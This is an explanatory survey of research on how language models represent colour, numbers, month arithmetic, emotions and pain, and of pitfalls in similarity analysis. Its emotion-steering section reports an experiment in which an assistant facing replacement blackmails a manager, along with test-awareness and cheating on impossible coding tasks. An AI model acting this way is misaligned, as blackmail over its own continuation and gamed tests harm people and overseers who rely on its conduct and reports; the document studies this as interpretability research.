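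Huh and colleagues also compared language models with vision models on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten nearest images according to the vision model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model, then measured the fraction that matched. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether that is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

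### Perception came before the text

The agreement may also arise because people's perception had already shaped the text. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) describes collections of text as samples of a society's collective sensory and physical experience. If so, a language model can learn how colours look to people because the people who wrote its training data could see.

People also influence what photographs show. Engineers design cameras to record colours as human eyes distinguish them, and people choose what to photograph. Agreement between images and text could therefore come from the world, from human vision or from both.

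In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate how similar pairs of colours were. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 and produced a colour wheel. Wavelengths form a line, so light alone cannot explain the wheel. GPT-4 had also learned from images, but the ratings of its text-only predecessors still correlated with people's at above 0.6. The researchers specified each colour by a hex code, which lists its amounts of red, green and blue, so the code could have supplied part of the wheel. Engineers designed that code to suit human vision.

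Huh and colleagues could reply that human vision is a fairly good guide to reality, so learning from it still leads to a model of the world. The two explanations differ most clearly on things people cannot perceive. For example, many flowers have ultraviolet patterns that bees can see, but a text-trained model can learn about them only because scientists have measured and described them.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that meaning has a common structure across languages, images and sound, but rejects the Platonic explanation of it as metaphysically implausible. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) argues that text conveys the relations between things but not their perceptual content, which would explain why people born blind know less about animals' colours than about their other features.

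### How much do the models share?

Larger models can appear to converge for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić identified two such reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). First, the agreement expected by chance on measures such as centred kernel alignment grows with the number of activations per layer. Second, researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from.

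To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which items belonged together, repeated the whole search many times, and counted only agreement above what shuffled data usually produced. After this correction, measures of the overall layout showed little convergence, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. Chance agreement for ten neighbours among 1,024 items is about 0.01, whatever the size of the layer.

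Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even this agreement is coarse. In a small collection, a vision model and a language model may both match a car with the same distant neighbour because there is nothing closer. In a large one, the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, agreement between vision and language models on an item's ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

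Agreement between vision and language models stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues always compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. The models therefore agree on broad categories but not on fine distinctions. More detailed captions increased the agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. The trend that Huh and colleagues had reported also levelled off. Recent models that did better on reasoning and knowledge tests matched vision models less closely than it predicted.

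Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, partly defend the trend. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a general knowledge test and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 for Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for careful descriptions written by people. Shortening those descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so their quality seems to matter more than their length. The trend did not extend to a mathematics test.

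Herbst and colleagues also found agreement above 0.3 between some vision and language models on good captions, versus about 0.5 between models of the same kind. But they compared ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so the result doesn't answer Koepke and colleagues' objection about fine distinctions. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) adds that such scores depend partly on how consistently a language model represents different captions of the same scene. Correcting for this changes how the models rank.

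The colour results are consistent with a coarse match between the models and CIELAB. Abdou and colleagues found that both grouped violet with purple, lavender and pink, but the order within such groups did not consistently match. Llama-2's map of places was similarly coarse.

### Different features, the same matrix

Two systems can have nearly identical dissimilarity matrices even though they respond to different properties, if those properties happen to vary together. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this the mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. For example, a system that recorded only how shiny objects are could match one that recorded only their shape, if the shiny objects in the test were also similar in shape.

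To demonstrate the effect, they trained a network to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten categories. They then trained other networks on copies of the photographs, each with one added pixel that indicated its category. For one of these networks, they placed the pixels so that the distances between them followed the first network's distances between categories.

That network learned to rely entirely on the pixel. It sorted the altered photographs perfectly but did little better than chance on the originals. On altered photographs, its RSA score with the normal network was nearly as high as the score between two normal networks. When Dujmović and colleagues arranged the pixels differently, the networks still used only the pixel, but the score was much lower. They found a similar result with recordings from macaque visual cortex. A network that relied on a small added patch matched the recordings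 as well as a network trained on normal images did.

Colour words could produce the same effect. "Violet" and "lavender" name similar colours, but both also name flowers. A language model that grouped them only as flowers would still match CIELAB on that pair.

### The same ability, different matrices

The opposite error is also possible. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that two codes can be equally useful and still have different matrices. Its simplest example has four neurons spaced evenly around a ring. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the stimulus, or zero if the cosine is negative.

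The stimuli could be four hues a quarter-turn apart on a colour wheel. If the neurons' preferred directions line up with the hues, each hue activates one neuron. If the whole set of neurons is rotated by 45 degrees, each hue activates two:

| Hue | Activations, no rotation | Activations, rotated 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0, 0, 0.71 |
| Yellow | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 |
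| Green | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.71, 0.71, 0 |
| Blue | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.71, 0.71 |

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth measure similarity by the dot product. Without the rotation, every pair of different tested hues has a similarity of 0, so the matrix shows no ring. With it, neighbouring hues have a similarity of 0.5 and opposite hues 0, so the ring appears. A linear readout can recover any direction on the wheel perfectly from either code. The apparent difference depends partly on which hues are tested, because in-between hues activate two neurons in the unrotated code and would show the ring there too.

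When neurons respond this broadly, adding more of them quickly shrinks the effect. The similarity of two hues a quarter-turn apart can vary by 0.5 with four neurons, but by only about 0.1 with eight. Large networks can still show the effect, because training sometimes left only four effective directions among 15 neurons. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 networks to reproduce rotated images of a handwritten character. A network's performance had no clear relation to how its neurons were rotated, but the similarity between two networks fell sharply as their rotations differed. They don't reject similarity matrices, and note that the differences can be worth studying.

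### Easy features dominate the score

RSA also gives most weight to whatever makes activations vary most, which need not be what matters most for the network's output. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to compute two features of its input. The easy feature was a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one required a more complicated calculation. The network computed both perfectly on new inputs, but the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in its last hidden layer and the hard one for only about 5%.

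Under RSA, this network looked very similar to one that had learned only the easy feature, and very different from one that had learned only the hard feature. Even networks trained on the same hard task did not look particularly similar to each other.

One cause is that networks usually learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Another cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways that produce different distances. The original study, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), found similar biases towards features that are more common in the data.

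A language model also has to represent a colour word's grammar and associations, which may vary more than its colour does. A low RSA score with CIELAB therefore doesn't show that the model lacks information about colour. Mistral 7B matched CIELAB only weakly even in its best layers, but Loyola and colleagues' linear probe separated its representations of warm and cool colours with 96.7% accuracy.

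### Separating the candidates

The best protection against the mimic effect is to choose items for which the candidate sources would produce different structures. "Black" and "white" often appear together in text but are at opposite ends of the lightness scale in CIELAB. A test with many such pairs could show whether a model's structure reflects co-occurrence or appearance.

When the items can't be changed, partial correlation can remove a known candidate. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, did this for eleven vision models. They wanted to know whether the models represent colours as people categorise them, with overlapping categories such as "red" and "dark red". Their reference was COLIBRI, a system of 86 colour categories fitted to a survey of 2,496 people. Colours in the same category also tend to be close in CIELAB, so a raw match could come from distance alone. They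 therefore held CIELAB distance fixed. These are the results for five of the models on images of shaded spheres:

| Model | What it learned from | Correlation with human categories | With CIELAB held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-large | Images with hidden parts to fill in | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| DINOv2-base | Images without labels | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| CLIP-B | Images and captions | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SigLIP-2-L | Images and captions | 0.54 | 0.28 |
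| OpenCLIP-L | Images and captions | 0.44 | −0.03 |

CIELAB distance accounts for all of OpenCLIP-L's respectable raw correlation. SigLIP-2-L ranks below CLIP-B on raw correlation but above it after correcting for CIELAB distance. The test images also mattered, since CLIP-B's raw correlation was only 0.40 on flat patches of colour.

MAE-large matched human categories best although it learned without captions or category labels, so its match cannot have come from text. The match may reflect distances between colours' red, green and blue (RGB) values rather than human categories, because COLIBRI calculates its categories from those values and MAE learns by reconstructing pixels. RGB distances differ from CIELAB distances, so holding both fixed would test this.

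Behaviour can reveal differences between networks that a matrix doesn't show. Dujmović and colleagues' networks had similar matrices, but removing one pixel from each photograph made only one network fail.

To separate the effect of language from that of colour, Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name 330 colours from their hex codes in English and in Russian, which has separate basic words for light blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*). In Russian, GPT-4 used *goluboy* as the main name for 33 colours and *siniy* for 18, compared with 26 and 29 for Russian speakers. The model and codes were the same in both languages, so the difference in naming must come from the language. Researchers could run the same test on activations. If light and dark blue were further apart in Russian sentences than in English ones, text structure would have changed the model's internal layout of colour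 as well as its choice of words.

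## Numbers: magnitude, digits and tokens

The quantity 331 can also be written as three hundred and thirty-one, or as 11023 in base 4, so researchers can change a number's notation without changing its size. Magnitude, digit strings and token boundaries are three of the four possible sources of a model's internal structure, and researchers can write each of them as a formula. Magnitude is domain structure, since 331 is closer to 357 than to 231 in any notation. Digit strings are a human convention that reaches a model through text. Token boundaries, which determine whether a model receives 331 as one unit or three, are part of the designer's representation.

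### Two neighbours for 331

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, tested magnitude against digits. Their formula for magnitude is

distance = 1 − e^(−|log *x* − log *y*|)

For positive numbers, this equals 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. The distance depends on ratios, so 10 and 20 are 0.5 apart but 500 and 510 only 0.02. For digits they used edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions that turn one string into the other. The two measures give 331 different neighbours:

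| Compared with 331 | Magnitude distance | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 231 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 357 | 0.07 | 2 |

Marjieh and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1, how similar two numbers are on a scale from 0 to 1. They did this for every pair from 0 to 999, which took a million ratings per model. The ratings form a matrix like those in RSA, but collecting them requires no access to activations, so the method also works on closed models. They then predicted the ratings from a weighted sum of the two measures, and from each measure alone. In two further rounds, they marked the numbers as integers or as strings of text, using the programming terms int() and str(). These are the average R² values:

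| Prompt | Both measures | Magnitude alone | Edit distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Marked as integers | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Marked as strings | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The separate values for plain numbers add up to more than 0.73 because numbers that share digits are often also close in size. Edit distance adds about 0.12 to what magnitude explains, while magnitude adds about 0.51 to what edit distance explains. Magnitude is the stronger influence, but marking the numbers as integers did not remove the effect of the digits.

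Changing the notation from base 10 to base 4 had a larger effect. For Llama-3.1-70b, the R² for magnitude alone fell from 0.78 to 0.34, while the R² for edit distance rose from 0.11 to 0.37. For GPT-4o, magnitude fell from 0.43 to 0.30 and edit distance rose from 0.36 to 0.43. Magnitude had the higher R² in base 10 for both models, and edit distance had the higher R² in base 4. The quantities were the same in both bases, so the change must come from how the prompt presented them.

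Labelling integers as years instead of numbers can also change models' similarity ratings. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to compare the integers from 1525 to 2524, once as numbers and once as years. For numbers, a logarithmic distance fitted most models best. For years, the best fit for most models was a formula that measures each year's distance from 2025 on a logarithmic scale, so that years far from the present seem more alike. The digits and tokens were the same in both versions, so the difference most likely comes from what people write about years.

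### Ratings, activations and decisions

Marjieh and colleagues also probed the activations of Llama-3.1-8b at the last token before its rating. They trained two linear probes on 9,500 pairs of numbers, one to predict magnitude distance and the other to predict edit distance, and tested both on all pairs below 500. The magnitude probe's output correlated with true magnitude distance at 0.92 and with edit distance at 0.39. The edit-distance probe's output correlated with edit distance at 0.65 and with magnitude distance at 0.53.

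Some of this mixing is unavoidable, because the two true distances correlate at 0.27. If each probe had picked up only its intended distance plus unrelated noise, the cross-correlations would be about 0.24 and 0.17. The actual values are much higher, so the probes did not separate the two kinds of closeness cleanly. But the model was about to give a rating that depends on both kinds, and the probes may have picked up that rating rather than how the model stores numbers.

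The last experiment tested a practical decision in which a model had to choose the test tube with a compound concentration closer to a target. For example, the target might be 785 parts per million and the tubes 685 and 791. Llama-3.1-8b wrongly chose the tube with the more similar digits, 685 in this example, 37% of the time, Llama-3.1-70b 11% and GPT-4o 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, such as a target of 25337 and a choice between 15337 and 26886, the error rates were 47%, 19% and 0.4%.

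GPT-4o's near-perfect choices are hard to reconcile with its ratings, where edit distance alone explained 36% of the variation. The simplest explanation is that "similar" is ambiguous. Without context, a model can reasonably count shared digits as similarity, and GPT-4o could still use magnitude when the task required it. When Marjieh and colleagues replaced "similar" with "close" in GPT-4o's prompt, its ratings reflected magnitude more, though digits still had some effect. Ratings therefore partly measure how a model interprets the question. The smaller Llama model's errors are better evidence that digits interfere with its use of magnitude.

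### What single tokens control for

Marjieh and colleagues stopped at 999 because, they report, all six models represent every integer up to that point as a single token. A model therefore receives 331 and 231 as two unrelated vocabulary entries, and the input doesn't show that they share digits. If edit distance still predicts the model's ratings, the model must have learned from text which tokens have similar spellings.

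The control probably fails for one of the six models, Mixtral-8x22B. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) found that Mistral 7B, a smaller model from the same company, splits even these numbers into digits.

Because the study keeps each number in one token, it also can't measure the effect of token boundaries. Designers place these boundaries differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. Some tokenizers group digits in threes from the left, so 1337 becomes 133 and 7.

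This grouping splits the five-digit target 25337 into 253 and 37. The wrong answer, 15337, becomes 153 and 37, so it shares a token with the target, while the right answer, 26886, shares none. The higher error rates for five-digit numbers could therefore come from tokens as well as from longer strings. The base 4 result has the same weakness, because 936 of the 1,000 numbers have four or five digits in base 4, too many for a single Llama token.

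In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) added a separate measure for tokens, which counts edits in tokens instead of characters. Their measurements are also more recent, which is useful because developers have since replaced all six chat models that Marjieh and colleagues tested. They studied 24 embedding models, including three from the Qwen3 family, using 50 random integers and 50 random decimals between −1,000 and 1,000. In 19 models, similarity followed one of the two edit distances more closely than numerical value. For pairs of integers, similarity followed character edit distance more closely than numerical value in all 24.

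In 17 of the models, the tokenizer does not simply split numbers into characters, so character edits and token edits give different distances. Character edits fitted better in 14 of these models, which suggests that spelling matters more than token boundaries. However, Opitz and Michail used the plain difference between values, which fitted the chat models worse than logarithmic distance did, so they may have underestimated the effect of magnitude. Embedding models also learn to match texts, and treating similar strings as similar is useful for dates or product codes.

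### Is it a human number line?

People distinguish 10 from 20 more easily than 500 from 510. Psychologists explain this with a mental number line that is roughly logarithmic, so larger numbers lie closer together. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar compression inside language models and compares it to the human one.

Cacioli used representational similarity analysis on 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 to test whether models represent numbers on a logarithmic or a linear scale. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B, distances between activations correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with differences between the numbers' logarithms, and at 0.51 to 0.69 with differences between the numbers themselves. The number of digits explained some of the variation, but much less than magnitude did.

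A system without human senses could get the same scale from how often people write each number. Cacioli counted six million integers in web text and found that frequency falls roughly as *n*^(−0.77), so 10 is about six times as common as 100. If frequency fell exactly as 1/*n*, people would write numbers between 10 and 100 about as often in total as numbers between 100 and 1,000. A system that gave equal space to equal numbers of mentions would then give those two ranges the same space, as a logarithmic scale does.

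The frequencies don't match the scale exactly. On this simple argument, an exponent of 0.77 would place each number at a position proportional to *n*^0.23. The best-fitting power in the models was about 0.01, which is practically a logarithm. Cacioli considers 0.77 close enough but acknowledges that the evidence is correlational. As a control, he tested 26 nouns with matching frequencies, and they formed no such scale. This shows that a word's frequency doesn't determine its position, but the frequencies of numbers may still affect how a model spaces them.

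Human judgements of quantity also become more variable as quantities grow, but in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026), the models' activations varied slightly less across five sentences for large numbers than for small ones. This variation correlated with a number's frequency in text at about 0.84, perhaps because common numbers appear in more varied contexts. Variation across sentences is only a rough equivalent of noise in a brain, and frequency is hard to separate from size because small numbers are more common. Still, the models seem to resemble people only in the shape of the scale.

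The comparison with brains also depends on how researchers select neurons. Some neurons in animals respond most to one quantity and less to smaller or larger ones. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for such neurons in 17 open models with up to 72 billion weights. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with number, they found only neurons whose activity steadily rose or fell as the number increased. When they used a criterion that allowed for a peak in the middle, they found peaked neurons in every model.

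Wu and colleagues then compared each neuron's responses to the same numbers written as digits and as words, such as "17" and "seventeen", which have no characters in common. In Llama, Phi and Mistral models, peaked neurons' responses to the two formats correlated at 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. The peaked neurons therefore respond partly to magnitude, regardless of notation. The evidence was weaker for Qwen models.

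### Codes that repeat every ten numbers

A number line, logarithmic or not, keeps 19 close to 20 and far from 99. But language models also represent numbers with waves along the number line. A wave that repeats every ten numbers has the same value for 9, 19 and 99, so it encodes the last digit. A wave that repeats every two numbers separates odd numbers from even ones.

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the token vectors of every pretrained model it examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and in static embeddings. It also found them in the raw frequencies of numbers in text, where they probably arise because people favour round numbers. So these waves alone are not evidence that a model has learned arithmetic.

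A stricter test is whether a linear probe can read a number's last digit from its vector. Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million weights on 10 billion tokens of web text, changing how numbers appeared in it. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect accuracy:

| Training text | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85 |
| The model sees at most one number at a time | 45 |
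| Numbers swapped for sequences from other documents | 29 |
| Every number redrawn at random with the usual frequencies | about 0 |

The waves remained in all four versions, because differences in how often numbers occur are enough to produce them. The last digits were readable only when numbers appeared in their usual contexts. An LSTM, an older type of network, had an even stronger wave with a period of ten, but its last digits were unreadable because its vectors for numbers with the same last digit differed too much from one another.

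Every number in this experiment was a single token, so the model never saw the last digit as a separate character. It learned from how people use these tokens which ones end in the same digit. This helps explain how edit distance could affect ratings of single-token numbers.

### Changing the tokenizer

Fu and colleagues also trained networks only on six-digit addition, with two tokenizers. When tokens held up to three digits, the networks developed the usual waves, and probes could read the last digit. When most numbers were single tokens, the networks didn't develop the waves, and probes couldn't read the last digit.

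The likely reason is carrying. A network that adds 650 and 480 in three-digit groups has to write 130 and carry 1, so it must compute the remainder after dividing by 1,000. Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 help because these numbers all divide 1,000. When the whole answer is one token, the network doesn't have to carry. Networks trained in base 15 had readable remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead. The periods thus follow the number system people chose, although no readable remainders emerged in base 16.

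A tokenizer determines both what a network reads and what it must write. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, varied the two separately in small transformers that added three-digit numbers. Some networks read whole numbers and wrote single digits, others did the reverse, and the rest used the same format for both. All numbers had the units digit first, so that a network could compute each digit without using the later ones.

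Baeumel and colleagues probed the networks at the equals sign, just before the answer. In networks that output one digit at a time, the probes could recover the units digit but did little better than chance on the tens and hundreds. In networks that output the whole number at once, the probes could recover all three digits by the last layer. The input format made little difference to this pattern but did affect accuracy. Among networks that output the whole number at once, the best five averaged 98.9% when the input was split into single digits and 85.3% when numbers were input whole.

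Two language models can represent the same sum differently because their designers chose different ways to split numbers into tokens. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that only about 10% stated how the models split numbers, while 69% compared models that split them differently without mentioning the difference.

Small networks trained only on addition may not be a good guide to language models, which seem to put numbers split across tokens back together. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes on a number's last token could identify the token before it with up to 99% accuracy. *TokSuite* (2025) provides 14 language models that share their architecture, starting weights and training data but have different tokenizers. Running the similarity ratings on these models would show how much token boundaries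 contribute to the ratings.

### Adding months in base ten

The decimal code also appears in domains whose cycle is not ten. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents months on a circle, so it could find the answer by moving six steps around it. Instead it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

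Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying part of the model's activations from one prompt to another. When they copied the part that carries the answer from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied activations from the August question into an unrelated addition, the model completed it with 14, or sometimes 114. The number matched the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high as matches. Questions with sums of 9 and 21 both have the answer September, but their activations produced different numbers. So at layer 18 of 32, the model represents the sum and has not yet converted it to a month.

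The model stores the sum in waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, but not 12. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these waves on ordinary addition, then used the probes to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. They also found 28 neurons in layer 18 that take part in addition, many of which the model also uses for calendar and clock questions. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%.

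This complicates the earlier finding that models use their circles for calendar arithmetic. In Llama-3.1-8B the circle is present at the month's own token, but where the model computes the answer, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find one until at least four layers after the addition. The model represents months in a way shaped by the cycle of the year but counts them in a way shaped by decimal notation. It can also fail to convert between the two. When it named the wrong month for a question such as what is twenty months after October, it had often computed the correct sum, in this case 30.

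Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and its tokenizer may partly explain their result. The tokenizer has a single token for 14, so the model has learned to compute such sums whole. A model that writes 1 and then 4 has less need to represent the complete sum at once, and may have to count months in another way.

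## Emotion and pain in chat assistants: pretraining text or the developer's training

Developers keep training a chat assistant after it has learned from human text. This later training shapes the assistant's manner, so it could also affect how the model represents emotions. An assistant that represents joy and sadness as opposites may have learned this from novels and forum posts, or from being trained to console sad users.

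### Two stages of training

During pretraining, a network learns to predict text written mostly by people. The resulting base model will continue any kind of text, from a love story to an advertisement. During post-training, the developer then teaches the base model to answer as one character, a helpful assistant. This stage commonly includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good answers.

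Researchers can extract the same representation from a model before and after post-training. A structure already present in the base model can't have originated in post-training, while one that appears only afterwards must depend on it. The comparison doesn't show whether a structure comes from human text or from the world the text describes. Developers also choose the pretraining text, so they influence even the base model.

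For emotions, domain structure means the relations among emotions as people experience them. Psychologists often describe these relations with two dimensions, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to agitated). Fear and excitement are both high in arousal but opposite in valence. Psychologists commonly measure these dimensions by asking people to rate emotion words, so the measured structure also depends partly on language.

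### Vectors for 171 emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat assistant from Anthropic, the company they work for. They had the model write 12 short stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. The prompt banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the emotion through actions, body language, dialogue and circumstances. They then fed the stories back into the model and computed a vector for each emotion:

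1. Average the activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, when the emotion should be clear.
2. Average the results over all stories about one emotion, and subtract the average over all emotions.
3. Find the main directions in which activations vary across emotionally neutral dialogues, and remove them from the vector.

Similar emotions had similar vectors, with fear near anxiety and joy near excitement. For the 45 emotions that had human ratings, the first principal component of the 171 vectors correlated with valence ratings at 0.81, and the second correlated with arousal ratings at 0.66.

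Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by this arrangement and treated it as a sanity check. They expected that a simple embedding model might produce something similar from the stories, or even from the emotion words alone. Claude wrote the stories after its post-training, so the vectors capture emotions only as Claude portrays them.

A test that keeps the wording almost constant is better evidence that the vectors respond to meaning. In one prompt, a user reports taking the painkiller Tylenol and feeling great. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, activation along the "terrified" vector rose in the later layers but showed no clear difference in the early ones.

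### What steering changed

Sofroniew and colleagues also added emotion vectors to the model's activations, a method called steering. In one experiment, the model repeatedly chose between two activities, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Steering towards "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering towards "hostile" lowered it by 303.

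Another experiment used a fictional company in which the model works as an email assistant. It learns that the company is about to replace it and that the manager in charge is having an affair. The table shows how often it resorted to blackmail:

| Steering | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

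The blackmail tests used an early version of the model because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether the emotion is positive or negative. In programming tasks with impossible requirements, steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat more, sometimes without any emotional language in its output, so the vector does more than make emotional words more likely.

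### The same vectors before and after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues think the model learned these vectors largely during pretraining, when it had to predict what characters in stories and conversations would do next. One reason is that the vectors aren't specific to the assistant. The model used nearly the same vectors for the current speaker's emotions whether that speaker was the assistant, the user or a generic "Person 1". It used a different set for the other speaker's emotions.

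They also compared Claude with its own base model. For each emotion, they measured how closely the activations matched its vector just before the assistant's reply. Across emotions, the two models' results correlated at 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally challenging ones. Post-training strengthened "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" and weakened "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". These changes were much the same for both kinds of prompt, with a correlation of 0.90. When a user asked how the model felt about Anthropic possibly retiring it, the "brooding" vector was strongly active only after post-training, while "cheerful" and "self-confident" became much weaker.

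Anthropic's training thus changed which emotion concepts were active just before the assistant responded. The comparison doesn't show whether training also changed how the emotion concepts are arranged, because the researchers used the same vectors for both models and assumed that each vector had kept its meaning.

### Comparing the arrangements

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, looked for the arrangement in the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has no assistant training. He had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new stories to the same design. The first component correlated with valence at 0.72 and the second with arousal at 0.67. He did not count arousal as replicated, because the match appeared only in late layers and with the full list of emotions. The valence axis was more stable, so a model can learn it without assistant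 training.

In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), Hollowell extracted separate vectors from the base and instruction-tuned versions of three Gemma 2 models. These are the correlations with human ratings:

| Model | Valence, base | Valence, tuned | Arousal, base | Arousal, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.711 | 0.764 | 0.499 | 0.363 |
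| 9B | 0.715 | 0.777 | 0.577 | 0.554 |
| 27B | 0.720 | 0.772 | 0.668 | 0.578 |

Tuning slightly raised the match with valence and lowered the match with arousal at every size. Averaged over the three sizes, both changes were below the threshold of 0.15 that Hollowell had set in advance. That threshold was strict, and a later analysis suggested that the small changes were real.

He also used RSA to compare the models' tables of similarities between all 171 vectors. Agreement was above 0.99 in every comparison (1 means identical). Instruction tuning changed the tables no more consistently than a change in model size did. Google trained the 27B model from scratch but trained the two smaller ones to imitate a larger model, so the 27B pair gives the cleanest before-and-after comparison.

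Much of this agreement may come from the stories, since all six models read the same ones. In a related test, Hollowell split the topics into two halves and tried to match each emotion in one half to the same emotion in the other. Word counts alone matched about 88% of the emotions. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence that the models share a concept of emotion beyond vocabulary. It is still evidence against the arrangement coming from post-training, because the base models show it too.

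At every model size, the vectors for "regretful", "guilty" and "remorseful" were among those that tuning moved most. On neutral dialogues, tuning the 27B model also weakened activation along these vectors and strengthened it along those for "resigned", "docile" and "indifferent". These shifts were at most weakly related to those in Claude. Hollowell used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that developers change a structure their models share in different ways.

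### Evidence that tuning reorganises more

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) found larger changes with a different measure. Its silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when texts about the same emotion lie close together and apart from texts about other emotions. Instruction tuning raised the score from 0.044 to 0.091 in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and the texts also grouped less by test set. In a Gemma model with 9 billion weights, tuning lowered the score from 0.089 to 0.038.

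All these scores are close to zero, so the groups overlapped heavily before and after tuning. The results may also be compatible with Hollowell's, because each of his vectors is an average over 1,200 stories, which removes most of the variation between individual texts. A silhouette score depends on that variation, so tuning could change the score by making individual texts easier or harder to sort, without moving the averages much.

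Hollowell describes two further comparisons. Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained probes to recognise emotions in Reddit posts and found that fine-tuning changed their accuracy by only a few percentage points. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2026) found that tuning largely preserved the order of emotions along the main components in Llama and OLMo models, but that distances between neighbouring emotions were more distorted in the tuned models. On the assistant's character as a whole, Sofroniew and colleagues cite Lu and others, who found that the default assistant blends character types from pretraining.

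### A direction for pain

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, asked whether models represent pain separately from other unpleasant states. They tested 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion weights, 11 of them base models and 14 instruction-tuned. Their main dataset has 200 sentences, such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". Half describe pain in a broad sense, including grief, humiliation and repeated failure. The other half are controls, which cover fear, anger or disgust, bad events in the world, painless bodily sensations and neutral statements.

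The researchers computed the pain direction by subtracting the average activation for the controls from the average for the pain sentences, then removing from this difference the main directions in which the controls differ from one another. A sentence's score is the dot product of its activation with the pain direction.

They measured separation by AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three pain sentences score 5, 4 and 2, and three controls score 3, 1 and 0, the pain sentence scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

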